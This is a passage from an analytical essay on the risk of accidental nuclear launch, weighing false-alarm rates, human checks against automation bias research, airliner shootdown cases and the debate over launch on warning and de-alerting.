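Paté‐Cornell and Neu counted both kinds of error when they compared launch policies. Their method covers sensors, communication links, computers and the steps that authorise a launch. It includes what they call a very crude analysis of how many forces would survive. A country that waits for impact has more time to discover a false alarm, but a real attack may destroy the weapons or links it needs to respond.

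In the model, failures to respond come from equipment that malfunctions and forces that the enemy destroys. Automating the decision would raise *p* only where people would have hesitated, disbelieved a true warning or run out of time. It would not repair a broken sensor or bring back a destroyed missile, so an estimate of its benefit should exclude those failures.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) considered only crises. Using NORAD's data, they found that if a country planned to launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They did not estimate how often crises occur. If one lengthy crisis occurred every 50 years, their result would imply an average of about one such alarm per century.

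This figure is the same as the crisis-only mean in the later model, but the agreement is weak evidence because Barrett and colleagues took their decision times, and part of the basis for their resolution times, from Wallace and colleagues. The two figures also measure different things, dangerous alarms in one case and launches in the other.

Marsh objected to an earlier simulation in which Sennott and Crissey counted every Missile Display Conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed that a launch would follow automatically if people took too long to resolve one. NORAD defined false alarms more narrowly, and Marsh stressed that a person judged the data at every stage. The objection is sound for peacetime but weaker for a crisis, when by Bruce Blair's account NORAD would have treated even the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. It would fail completely for a machine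 programmed to launch unless somebody cancelled the alarm in time, because delay would then lead automatically to a launch, as Sennott and Crissey assumed.

### When sensors fail together

The most reassuring estimate is Marsh's, of about 20,000 years between simultaneous false reports from satellites and radars. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and Marsh allowed three minutes to carry out a launch order, so a second false alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so at one false alarm a year the chance of another within 27 minutes is 27/525,600, or once in 19,467 years on average. For a submarine missile, the window is nine minutes and the average wait is 58,400 years.

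Marsh considered these figures cautious because they include pairs of false alarms from the same kind of sensor. The thesis concludes that the United States would probably never launch by accident if it required both kinds of sensor to agree. If it relied on only one kind, it would face a false alarm about once a year, and the president would have to decide whether to act on it.

But the calculation assumes that one false alarm does not make another more likely, and the six alarms behind Marsh's rate are a poor basis for that assumption. Marsh states that in each case the sensor site had no indication of a launch, which is wrong for at least two of them. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* records that a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, caused the alarm of 3 October 1979 by mistaking a space object for a missile.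 Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm of March 1980 to real Soviet missiles.

Marsh's description does fit the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which came from faults in computers and communications. Such faults make the problem worse, because a single one can imitate reports from both kinds of sensor, without two separate errors happening at once.

If even a small share of false alarms had a common cause, that would negate the protection Marsh calculated. The table keeps the rate at one serious false alarm a year and varies the share in which a single cause makes satellites and radars appear to agree.

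| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Average time between false agreements |
|---|---|
| None | 19,467 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,600 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 950 years |
| 1 in 100 | about 100 years |
| 1 in 10 | about 10 years |

The worked example's limit of one in 5,200 years allows no more than about one alarm in 7,000 to have a common cause. Showing this from experience with 95% confidence would take about 21,000 serious false alarms without a false agreement, or about 21,000 years at one alarm a year.

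Faults outside the sensors were also fairly common. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or a piece of communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year. NORAD had kept no record of these errors before June 1980. Most were presumably trivial, but if one in 1,000 had looked convincingly like an attack, such an error would have occurred about once every 400 years.

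A machine connected directly to the sensors would avoid many of these faults, but it could still respond to a real rocket that was not part of an attack. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* gives the example of an American long-range missile carrying a conventional warhead. Even if Russian satellites and radars both detected it correctly, Russia's leaders could still mistake it for a nuclear attack.

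Sensors that work on different physical principles can also deteriorate together if they depend on the same budget. In one of Barrett's scenarios, falling oil and gas prices leave Russia unable to maintain its warning system. A radar becomes unreliable, and Russia cannot replace a lost satellite. Another satellite then detects flares near American missile fields, but debris destroys it before it can identify them. Operators would have to decide whether the satellite stopped transmitting because of an accident or sabotage.

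### Intelligence as a second source

A crisis can weaken the two-sensor rule even if all the equipment works, because according to Blair, strategic intelligence could take the place of one of the sensors. Two false sensor reports have to occur within minutes of each other to satisfy the rule, but intelligence can point towards war for weeks, and a single false sensor report during that time would then be enough.

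Suppose a crisis lasts three weeks, intelligence points to an attack throughout, and the two kinds of sensor together produce one serious false alarm a year. The chance of such an alarm during the crisis is about 6%. If such a crisis happens once in 50 years, a false high-confidence warning would occur about once in 900 years, instead of once in about 20,000. If ordinary unresolved alarms also count, as in the work of Wallace and colleagues, such a warning would occur about once a century.

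Russian procedures may change in a similar way. According to a book on Russian nuclear forces edited by Pavel Podvig, which Barrett and colleagues quote in their supplement, satellite warnings may matter less once Russian forces are on high alert. Radar data alone can then be enough for a "missile attack" signal, although the radars may have to track the target for longer and meet stricter criteria. The longer tracking restores some of the lost protection against false alarms but leaves less time to decide.

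Intelligence is also a poor independent check on the sensors, because the same tension can affect both. Countries in a crisis move forces and hold exercises, which analysts may read as preparations for war and sensors may detect as unusual activity. A false alarm could also spread between countries, according to an article published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. If one country readies its forces while it checks a false alarm, the other could notice and ready its own, which would seem to confirm the original alarm. The model by Barrett and colleagues leaves out this feedback, since it treats false alarms in the two countries as independent and adds their rates.

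### What can be known without a launch

Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch is enough to reject, with 95% confidence, a yearly probability above about 0.08. But this record does little to narrow the range below 0.08. The chance of 37 years without a mistaken launch would be 99% if the true yearly probability were 0.0002, 47% if it were the model's mean of 0.02, and still 7% if it were 0.07.

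Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that we can estimate the risk of a catastrophe before it has ever happened by breaking it into a sequence of smaller events. Engineers do this for nuclear power and spaceflight, but they can usually test components and observe many minor failures. No one can test how a president would react to a convincing false alarm in a real crisis. Hellman therefore estimates the risk only to an order of magnitude. He considers 10% a year almost surely too high for a full-scale nuclear war, and his own estimate, which Barrett and colleagues cite, is about 1% a year from all causes.

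Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, puts the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, counting crises, accidents and conventional wars that escalate. A 50% chance over 66 years is about 1% a year, which is close to Hellman's estimate.

A record of 66 years without a nuclear war between major powers tends to produce estimates near 1% a year even if the true risk is far lower, so the similarity between the two figures does not show that either is right. Someone who knew nothing about radars or missiles could start by treating every yearly probability as equally likely and, from that record alone, arrive at an average of 1/68, or about 1.5% a year.

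According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war are based largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) collected 60 historical incidents that might have led towards nuclear war, but they did not calculate a probability. Two of the three had worked on the 2013 model. Their decision not to calculate one seems justified, because a longer list of incidents does not show how close each one came to war.

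The 2013 model may overestimate or underestimate the risk. Barrett and colleagues think some inputs are too high, including the rate of crises, which they took mostly from the Cold War. But the model leaves out many possible failures. It also assumes that Soviet and Russian warning systems behave like the American one, and that alarm rates from around 1980 still applied in 2013.

Models of this kind are more useful for comparing measures, since many of the unknown quantities affect both sides of a comparison. Barrett and colleagues calculated the effect of keeping missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. If one country did this and the other believed it, the median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.005 a year. If both did, it would fall to 0.003.

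Moving the submarines away gives people more time to resolve an alarm. A country therefore gains some of the time that automation is supposed to save while keeping its human check. This benefit depends on each country trusting the other to keep its submarines away. A country that relied on the longer warning could be more vulnerable if an enemy secretly moved a submarine close to its coast.

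## What a human check adds and how it fails

More warning time makes a mistaken launch less likely only if people can use it to tell a false alarm from a real attack. Whether they can depends on what evidence they have besides the alarm and how much they trust the machine that raised it.

### The human check as a second test

A human check works like a second medical test for a patient who has already tested positive. By Bayes' theorem, a person's approval changes the odds that an alarm is real as follows:

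odds after approval = odds before × (share of real alarms approved / share of false alarms approved)

In the worked example, about one alarm in 500 is real. People approve 81% of the real alarms that reach them and 1% of the false ones, so their approval multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 81. An approved alarm has about a 14% chance of being real.

The ratio can be that high only if people use evidence that the machine lacks. Petrov thought a five-missile attack made no sense, and American officers in 1979 and 1980 looked at the raw sensor data. But a president who sees only a screen announcing an attack will approve the same share of real and false alarms, because the screen looks the same in both cases. The ratio is then 1, and the approval is no evidence that the attack is real. Official promises of human control guarantee that a person decides, but that person may have no independent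 evidence.

An uninformed check can still lower total risk by making all responses less frequent. The table shows total risk in the worked example under four kinds of check, in units of *H*, the loss from a mistaken response.

| What the person does | Real alarms approved | False alarms approved | Chance that an approved alarm is real | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges on independent evidence | 81% | 1% | 14% | 0.0052 |
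| Approves half of all alarms at random | 50% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.25 |
| Approves every alarm | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| Refuses every alarm | 0% | 0% | None approved | 0.001 |

Refusing every alarm gives the lowest total because a response is worthwhile only if the alarm is more than 50% likely to be real, and careful approval raises the chance to only 14%. Responding would do better than never responding only if people approved fewer than one in 625 false alarms. This comparison leaves out deterrence, which a country would lose if its enemies knew that it refused every alarm.

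Adding people does not always add independent checks. Two officers who read the same display can make the same mistake, and an officer who hears a colleague's conclusion first may repeat it.

### When a more reliable system is more dangerous

The rate of mistaken launches, *fq* in the total-risk formula, depends on both the number of false alarms and how readily people believe them. Podvig argues qualitatively that improving a warning system can therefore backfire. Operators of the American system consider it highly reliable, so they might not question a false but credible warning. The Russian system deteriorated after 1991, and Podvig thinks the resulting loss of confidence was probably good. He was especially wary of a one-time repair, because operators would start to trust the system before they had seen how well it worked.

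Suppose engineers upgrade the system in the worked example so that serious false alarms come once in 20 years instead of once in two. If people still believe 1% of them, mistaken launches fall from one in 200 years to one in 2,000. But if the upgrade makes people trust the system enough to believe 20%, mistaken launches rise to one in 100 years, twice the rate before the upgrade. The break-even point is 10%, where a tenfold rise in trust cancels the tenfold drop in false alarms.

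Podvig's argument fails if the improvement is large enough, because people cannot believe more than 100% of alarms. In this example, cutting false alarms more than a hundredfold would make mistaken launches rarer even if people believed every alarm. The argument also fails if people adjust their trust correctly, because the danger comes from trusting the system more than is justified. After an upgrade, they could keep demanding as much evidence as before and benefit from fewer false alarms. They would have reason to demand less only if that lowered total risk further.

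Greater trust would also lead people to respond to more real attacks. In the example, raising the response rate from 80% to 95% would prevent 0.00015*H* of loss a year if a correct response averts as much loss as a mistaken one causes. The doubling of mistaken launches would add 0.005*H* a year, about 33 times as much.

Automating the response amounts to believing every alarm that meets the machine's conditions. Once a country has automated, fewer false alarms always mean less risk, because trust cannot grow. The risk comes from the decision to automate. If a government automated the upgraded system because it had become reliable, it would have one mistaken launch in 20 years, compared with one in 2,000 years if people had stayed as sceptical as they were before the upgrade.

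Podvig did not measure how trust changes, but other researchers have found some support for his concern. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A mistaken launch after a false alarm would be an error of commission, the kind most experiments test for.

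Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure the advice's influence rather than the errors it caused.

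Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are shares of all rounds with AI advice. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjusting for other differences, the estimates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

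Military training may explain the difference, although the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers if the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were relying on the adviser's reputation, as Podvig feared operators would.

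People deferred much more to a current AI chatbot. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct but only 31.5% when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

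These results show how weak a second test can be. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.16, compared with 81 for the human check in the worked example. They could have worked out the answers themselves, but most either did not do so or did not trust their result. The puzzles were designed to mislead, so the ratio would probably be higher for ordinary questions.

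A second experiment, with 485 people, tested the effect of a 30-second limit. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). Research on doctors and other users is also inconclusive about whether time pressure increases automation bias, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Shaw and Nave's results suggest that a short deadline does harm by worsening people's own judgement, which is what a human check is supposed to add.

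Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by a wrong automated suggestion, but it does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

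Training people to evaluate AI output does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group's suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and that group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other. The effect on the three cases with errors was probably larger, since the score is an average across all six.

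The evidence for automation bias is weaker when experts do familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many of the studies reporting it used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Three studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias, and four more found none. The mammogram experiment is an exception, perhaps because its designers deliberately built up trust first.

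Differences in procedure probably explain part of the gap between the aircraft and chatbot experiments. In the aircraft task, people had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra work. Explanations from the machine may also increase over-reliance unless they make the answer easy to check.

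A warning centre could use the same method by having one officer judge the raw sensor data before seeing the computer's conclusion. This would make the check more independent, but it would take up some of the decision time.

None of these experiments involved nuclear warning crews. The participants received advice that was right at least half the time, whereas every alarm of a nuclear attack on the United States has been false. Officers who have seen many such alarms have good reason to be sceptical, but a president may never have seen one.

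### When people cause the mistaken response

Critics of human control can cite cases where people fired because they misread accurate data. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to decide.

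A crew member detected a radio identification code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically and the operator had initially set it to the area around the airfield. Shortly before the captain fired, another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, although it was climbing. Three others believed the same, but the investigation could not establish whether they had reached that belief independently or one person's mistake had spread to the rest.

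According to the investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system supplied accurate sensor data but could not identify types of aircraft, which was left to human judgement. The crew had no identification from Aegis to overrule, so their error was to misread the data. This contradicts Kahn and colleagues, who write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and describe the case as one of people rejecting a machine's correct answer.

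Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and concluded that the captain had acted reasonably. He thought the report of a descent had probably not been decisive, given the other uncertainties and the short time left. He also thought the mistaken F-14 identification had not been critical, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified and possibly hostile aircraft the same way. Crowe had some interest in that conclusion, because his own first public account had wrongly placed the airliner in a dive and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. There was also enough evidence for another crew to judge correctly, since the crew of a second American ship, USS Sides, identified the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired,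 according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

A machine might have done better, depending on its rule. One that fired only at descending aircraft would not have fired, since the recorded altitude was correct and showed no descent, but one that fired at any unidentified aircraft that came close without responding to warnings would have shot the airliner down. American commanders were already working under looser rules, adopted after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. A missed threat had led the Navy to accept a greater risk of responding to a false alarm.

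The second case also happened while an attack was expected. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. By Iran's official account, the crew had failed to realign their radar after moving the battery, so the airliner appeared to be approaching from the wrong direction. They mistook it for an incoming missile, could not reach their commanders and fired without the required approval.

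Iran's procedure included a second human check, but the crew could skip it. An electronic lock that prevented firing until the commanders approved would have stopped them. Automation can therefore make a mistaken response less likely if the machine can block a launch but not start one. Such a lock would also delay or prevent some responses to real attacks, especially if communications failed.

People may also hesitate when an attack is real. In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues recorded "algorithm aversion", meaning that people did not follow correct advice, in about 45% of rounds in both groups. This figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. The number of rounds they analysed closely matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that they did not exclude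 these people.

Hesitation matters most when attacks are common, as they can be for a warship in a combat zone. In the worked example, attacks are so rare that automating the response would raise total risk even if people never responded to a real attack.

### Whether restraint would hold in a crisis

None of the four alarms between 1979 and 1995 came during a direct military confrontation between the nuclear powers, so they are weak evidence of how people would behave in one. The closest experimental evidence comes from The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt. Each participant plays a US president who learns of incoming nuclear missiles. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the player has 15 minutes to decide and can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill 5 to 45 million people.

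Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation in late 2021 with students and Washington policy professionals, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Annelise Riles writes that two-thirds of participants chose to launch nuclear weapons, often even after a warning that the alarm might be false. Kütt, quoted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, said that "only very few decided not to respond".

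Two-thirds is twice the one-in-three chance of a launch that Barrett and colleagues assumed for a leader in calm conditions, and higher than the one in two they assumed for a crisis. A real president might be more cautious, since the participants knew that nobody would die. The options they were given may also have influenced them. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues that people who would normally be appalled by a nuclear strike may accept one when the alternative is far worse. A strike that kills 5 million people could seem moderate next to one that kills 45 million. Still, the simulation realistically reproduces a human check at its weakest, because the player has to decide without independent evidence of whether the attack is real.

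A crisis also weakens one of the best reasons to doubt an alarm, which is that an attack without any political cause seems implausible. During a confrontation, an attack seems plausible whether the alarm is real or false. The Vincennes crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airfield, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. This made an attack more plausible in general, but it could not show whether the particular aircraft was hostile.

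Podvig doubts that good relations would guarantee restraint, because a severe enough accident could immediately change how leaders saw the situation. He also describes a Soviet assumption that an attack would come only during a crisis, when forces would already be at higher readiness. Russian procedures therefore strongly discourage launching on warning in peacetime. That may have contributed to Russia's restraint in 1995, but the same procedures would make a launch easier in a crisis.

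Raw sensor data depend less on the political situation. If working satellites and radars detect nothing, that is evidence against an attack, even at the height of a crisis. Officers who have time to compare those data with the computer's warning are more likely to recognise a false alarm than a president who must judge whether an enemy would attack.

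## The arguments over launch on warning

Launch on warning takes away much of the time people need to compare evidence. A person still decides whether to launch, but waiting for better evidence puts the missiles at risk. It therefore falls between an unhurried human decision and an automatic response.

A country that rides out an attack can still respond afterwards, so *B* here should include only the extra loss that launching before impact would avert. If a later launch would avert as much, *B* is zero, and any added chance of a mistaken launch raises total risk unless the option to launch early also deters attacks.

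### An option or a policy

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) traces the American posture to 1979, when planners feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos and the command posts that controlled them. The launch sequence alone would take at least five of the 30 minutes before land-based missiles arrived.

American officials have denied that launching on warning is their policy. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, said in 1982 that it never had been, because a president would have too little time to decide well. Ford, a former State Department official, thinks the two sides of the debate often talk past each other. The United States and Russia both keep the option of launching on warning, but neither has committed to using it.

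Bruce Blair argued that this distinction might not hold during a real alarm, because leaders who doubted that they could retaliate after an attack would feel strong pressure to launch before it landed, whatever the official policy. Much of the debate is therefore about what would survive an attack.

### What would survive an attack

The case for launching early begins with the silos. An enemy knows where they are, and the missiles inside cannot move.

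In *Launch Under Attack*, published in War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silo missiles. They ran each attack 10,000 times, using estimates of missile accuracy and blast effects. One warhead per silo left about 205 missiles intact. An attack with every deployed Russian ballistic missile, which put three or four warheads on each silo, left about 102 intact.

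The larger attack used nearly 1,400 warheads, but the additional 1,000 or so destroyed only about 100 more missiles. The 400 silo missiles carry 400 warheads, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), so Russia would use more than four warheads for each American warhead it destroyed.

Montoya and Kemp favoured Russia by assuming that none of its missiles failed and that no explosion disrupted other incoming warheads. But they relied on published data on missile accuracy and silo strength, which could be wrong in either direction.

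More than half of the deployed American warheads, 970 out of 1,770, are on submarines. Montoya and Kemp count about 1,000 submarine warheads as surviving an attack, a figure that seems to include those on submarines in port, which an attack could destroy. Defenders of launch on warning worry that new technology will also expose submarines at sea. Montoya and Kemp see no evidence of this, and add that the United States could restore the policy if submarines at sea did become exposed.

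They also argue that the surviving silo missiles would have fewer targets. If the United States launched all 400 on warning, they estimate, about 300 would go to Russian silos and to missile, bomber and submarine bases, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out Russian attack, Russia's silos would be empty, so the 102 surviving missiles could cover the other targets. Launching early would therefore gain little, as William Odom had argued.

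This reasoning is weaker for a smaller attack. If Russia aimed only one warhead at each silo, it would still have most of its warheads, and the 205 surviving American missiles might not cover the remaining targets without submarines.

Silo missiles matter more to Russia than to the United States because Russia keeps a smaller share of its warheads at sea. Podvig calculated in 2006 that if each country cut its alert force to 500 warheads, as some experts proposed, fewer Russian missiles would survive an American first strike than with the 2005 forces. Such cuts would therefore not remove Russia's reason to launch on warning.

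### How much the option deters

Defenders also argue that vulnerable forces tempt an enemy to attack. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* uses this argument to support keeping silo missiles, because without them an enemy could destroy bombers at their bases and submarines in port with relatively few weapons. But destroying the silos would take hundreds of warheads whether or not the United States planned to launch early, so the argument supports having the missiles but has little bearing on when to fire them.

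The option to launch early does add uncertainty, because an attacker cannot know whether its warheads would hit loaded or empty silos. US Strategic Command has defended rapid response by arguing that it complicates an opponent's planning for a first strike. Herman Kahn, an early nuclear strategist, doubted that an enemy would find the threat convincing. The enemy might find a way to fool the warning system, or might not believe that a president would launch on evidence that could be wrong.

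McDonnell (2018) argues in *Prove It* that American submarines could already destroy any enemy, so no leader would gamble on a surprise attack. If so, launch on warning adds deterrence only against an enemy who would accept retaliation from the submarines and surviving silos, but not if it also included the 200 to 300 missiles that an early launch would save.

The worked example shows roughly how much deterrence the option would have to add. With a human check, the country launches by mistake once in 200 years, and riding out every alarm would prevent nearly all of those launches. Suppose launching early averts no extra loss once an attack has begun, and an attack and a mistaken launch are equally harmful. Giving up the option would then raise total risk only if real attacks increased from one in 1,000 years to more than about one in 170 years.

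In the Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, the first Trump administration promised to keep some forces on alert and retain the option of launching them promptly. McDonnell found that the administration asserted the danger of a surprise attack without weighing it against the danger of a mistaken launch. McDonnell was replying to Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, who wanted crews to train for surprise launch orders. They pointed out that even an unlikely attack could be a large risk, which is also true of an unlikely mistaken launch.

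The Biden administration's 2022 review kept the option to launch on warning, but wrote that the United States did not rely on it for a credible response because American forces could withstand an initial attack. The administration thus conceded much of the critics' argument about survival, which leaves added deterrence as the main justification for the option.

### Whether the warning is good enough

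Defenders of launch on warning accept that false alarms happen. They prefer to address them by adding sensors and cross-checks, which make mistakes rarer without giving up the ability to launch quickly.

Scott Sagan doubts that extra safeguards can solve the problem. He draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in unexpected ways, and events move too fast for anyone to improvise. Sagan thinks American nuclear command came to fit this description as computers and better sensors made launch on warning possible. An extra safeguard adds another part to the system and may hide a fault elsewhere. Other researchers are more optimistic. They point to organisations that do dangerous work, such as aircraft carrier crews, and have managed the risks through backup systems, training and a strong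 safety culture. Those organisations, unlike nuclear command, can learn from frequent real use of their systems.

Better sensors also cannot show whether a missile's warhead is armed or whether anyone ordered its launch. On 10 January 1984, a computer fault in an American Minuteman III produced a message that the missile was about to launch itself. Security forces hurried to park a truck on the silo lid, although the officer in charge later denied that the risk had been real. A missile that Russia launched by accident might be unarmed. Montoya and Kemp note that Russia has tested unarmed missiles from Dombarovsky, a base that also houses part of its nuclear force.

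One missile could not destroy hundreds of silos, so a president would have little reason to launch immediately in response. A convincing false report of a large attack is more dangerous. Falcone and colleagues warn that a terrorist group or a smaller state could feed false data into the warning system to start a war between larger powers. A major power could instead hide its missiles from the system, leaving the president even less time to decide.

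### Command links and the race to restore alert

The defenders have a better argument about the command system than about the missiles, since surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. Blair thought a massive attack would damage communications and command posts too badly for either country to carry out its planned retaliation. The attack might also kill the president. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, expects that getting a valid order from a successor would be very difficult.

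McDonnell is more confident and describes backup communications on the ground, in the air and in space that connect the forces to the president or a successor. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to settle the question. The answer also depends partly on what retaliation has to achieve. The American war plans that Blair studied required forces to hit a large share of Soviet targets, which takes many weapons and close coordination, but deterrence may require only that a few submarines receive an order, perhaps many hours after an attack.

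Unlike the defenders of launch on warning, Blair argued that if weak command links push leaders towards launching early, it would be safer to make an early launch physically impossible. De-alerting is meant to do this by changing weapons so that they need hours, days or longer to prepare for launch, for example by storing the warheads away from the missiles.

Critics of de-alerting fear that a crisis would set off a race to restore readiness. Each country would worry about being caught unprepared, and the first to finish would have a reason to strike while the other was still vulnerable. Ford compares this with the summer of 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on mobilising faster than Russia. Inspections could make matters worse by quickly revealing that the other side had begun to rearm. Without inspections, each side might suspect the other of secretly keeping missiles ready, and might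 do the same. Even Blair conceded that countries would be prone to "breakneck re-alerting" in a crisis. The Obama administration cited this danger in 2010 when it decided to leave nearly all silo missiles on alert.

The objection applies to visible de-alerting, but not to a president who keeps the missiles ready and decides to wait. Podvig criticizes that approach for a different reason. As long as the missiles can launch quickly, leaders can reverse that decision within minutes, and they are most likely to do so if the warning system reports a large attack.

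### The alternatives and what they give up

Winnefeld's proposal, "decide under attack", would let the president order a response that begins a few hours later, so the president would no longer have to choose between launching at once and possibly never responding. Submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving silo missiles would carry out the order. The president would cancel it if the warning turned out to be false, but it would stand if a real attack killed the president.

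The drawback of Winnefeld's proposal is that an attack would probably destroy many silo missiles before the response began. He would keep the option of launching them immediately if the president was certain of the attack, so the proposal would reduce the pressure to launch on warning but still allow it.

It would also reverse the default, since once the president has given the order, the response goes ahead unless someone cancels it. Winnefeld considers the remaining danger tiny, because a false warning and a launch order would have to coincide with the loss of the whole command system, or of the president with no successor at hand. But these events need not be independent. Falcone and colleagues, who support the proposal, acknowledge that an enemy could fake an attack on several systems and then cut communications. They expect the delay and other channels to make a mistaken launch less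 likely, since no real attack would have damaged those channels.

A president may also give an order more readily if it can be cancelled. Suppose presidents in the worked example ordered a delayed response to half of all false alarms, instead of an immediate response to 1% of them. Mistaken launches would become rarer only if fewer than one in 50 cancellations failed.

Podvig would instead lower alert levels in secret. Each country would keep its missiles unable to launch at short notice most of the time, but would regularly practise returning them to readiness. An enemy that could not tell when the missiles were ready would have to assume that they always were. The plan would need no treaty or inspections. Neither country could see the other restoring its forces, so each would have less reason to race to restore its own. However, a country could not launch on warning while its alert level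 was low. The plan would also do nothing to build trust, and it would depend on keeping the secret. Podvig admits that designing suitable ways to lower alert levels may require inside knowledge of the command systems.

A third alternative is to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast. Barrett and colleagues modelled both this and Podvig's proposal, assuming that a country lowers its alert level half the time. The table gives the median yearly probability of a mistaken launch by either the United States or Russia.

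| Measure | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both countries lower their alert levels half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| One country keeps its submarines away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both countries keep their submarines away | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

The result for lower alert levels follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a country cannot launch while its alert level is low. Lowering the level half the time therefore removes roughly half the risk. In a crisis, though, countries would probably restore full readiness, and most of the benefit would disappear when false alarms were most dangerous.

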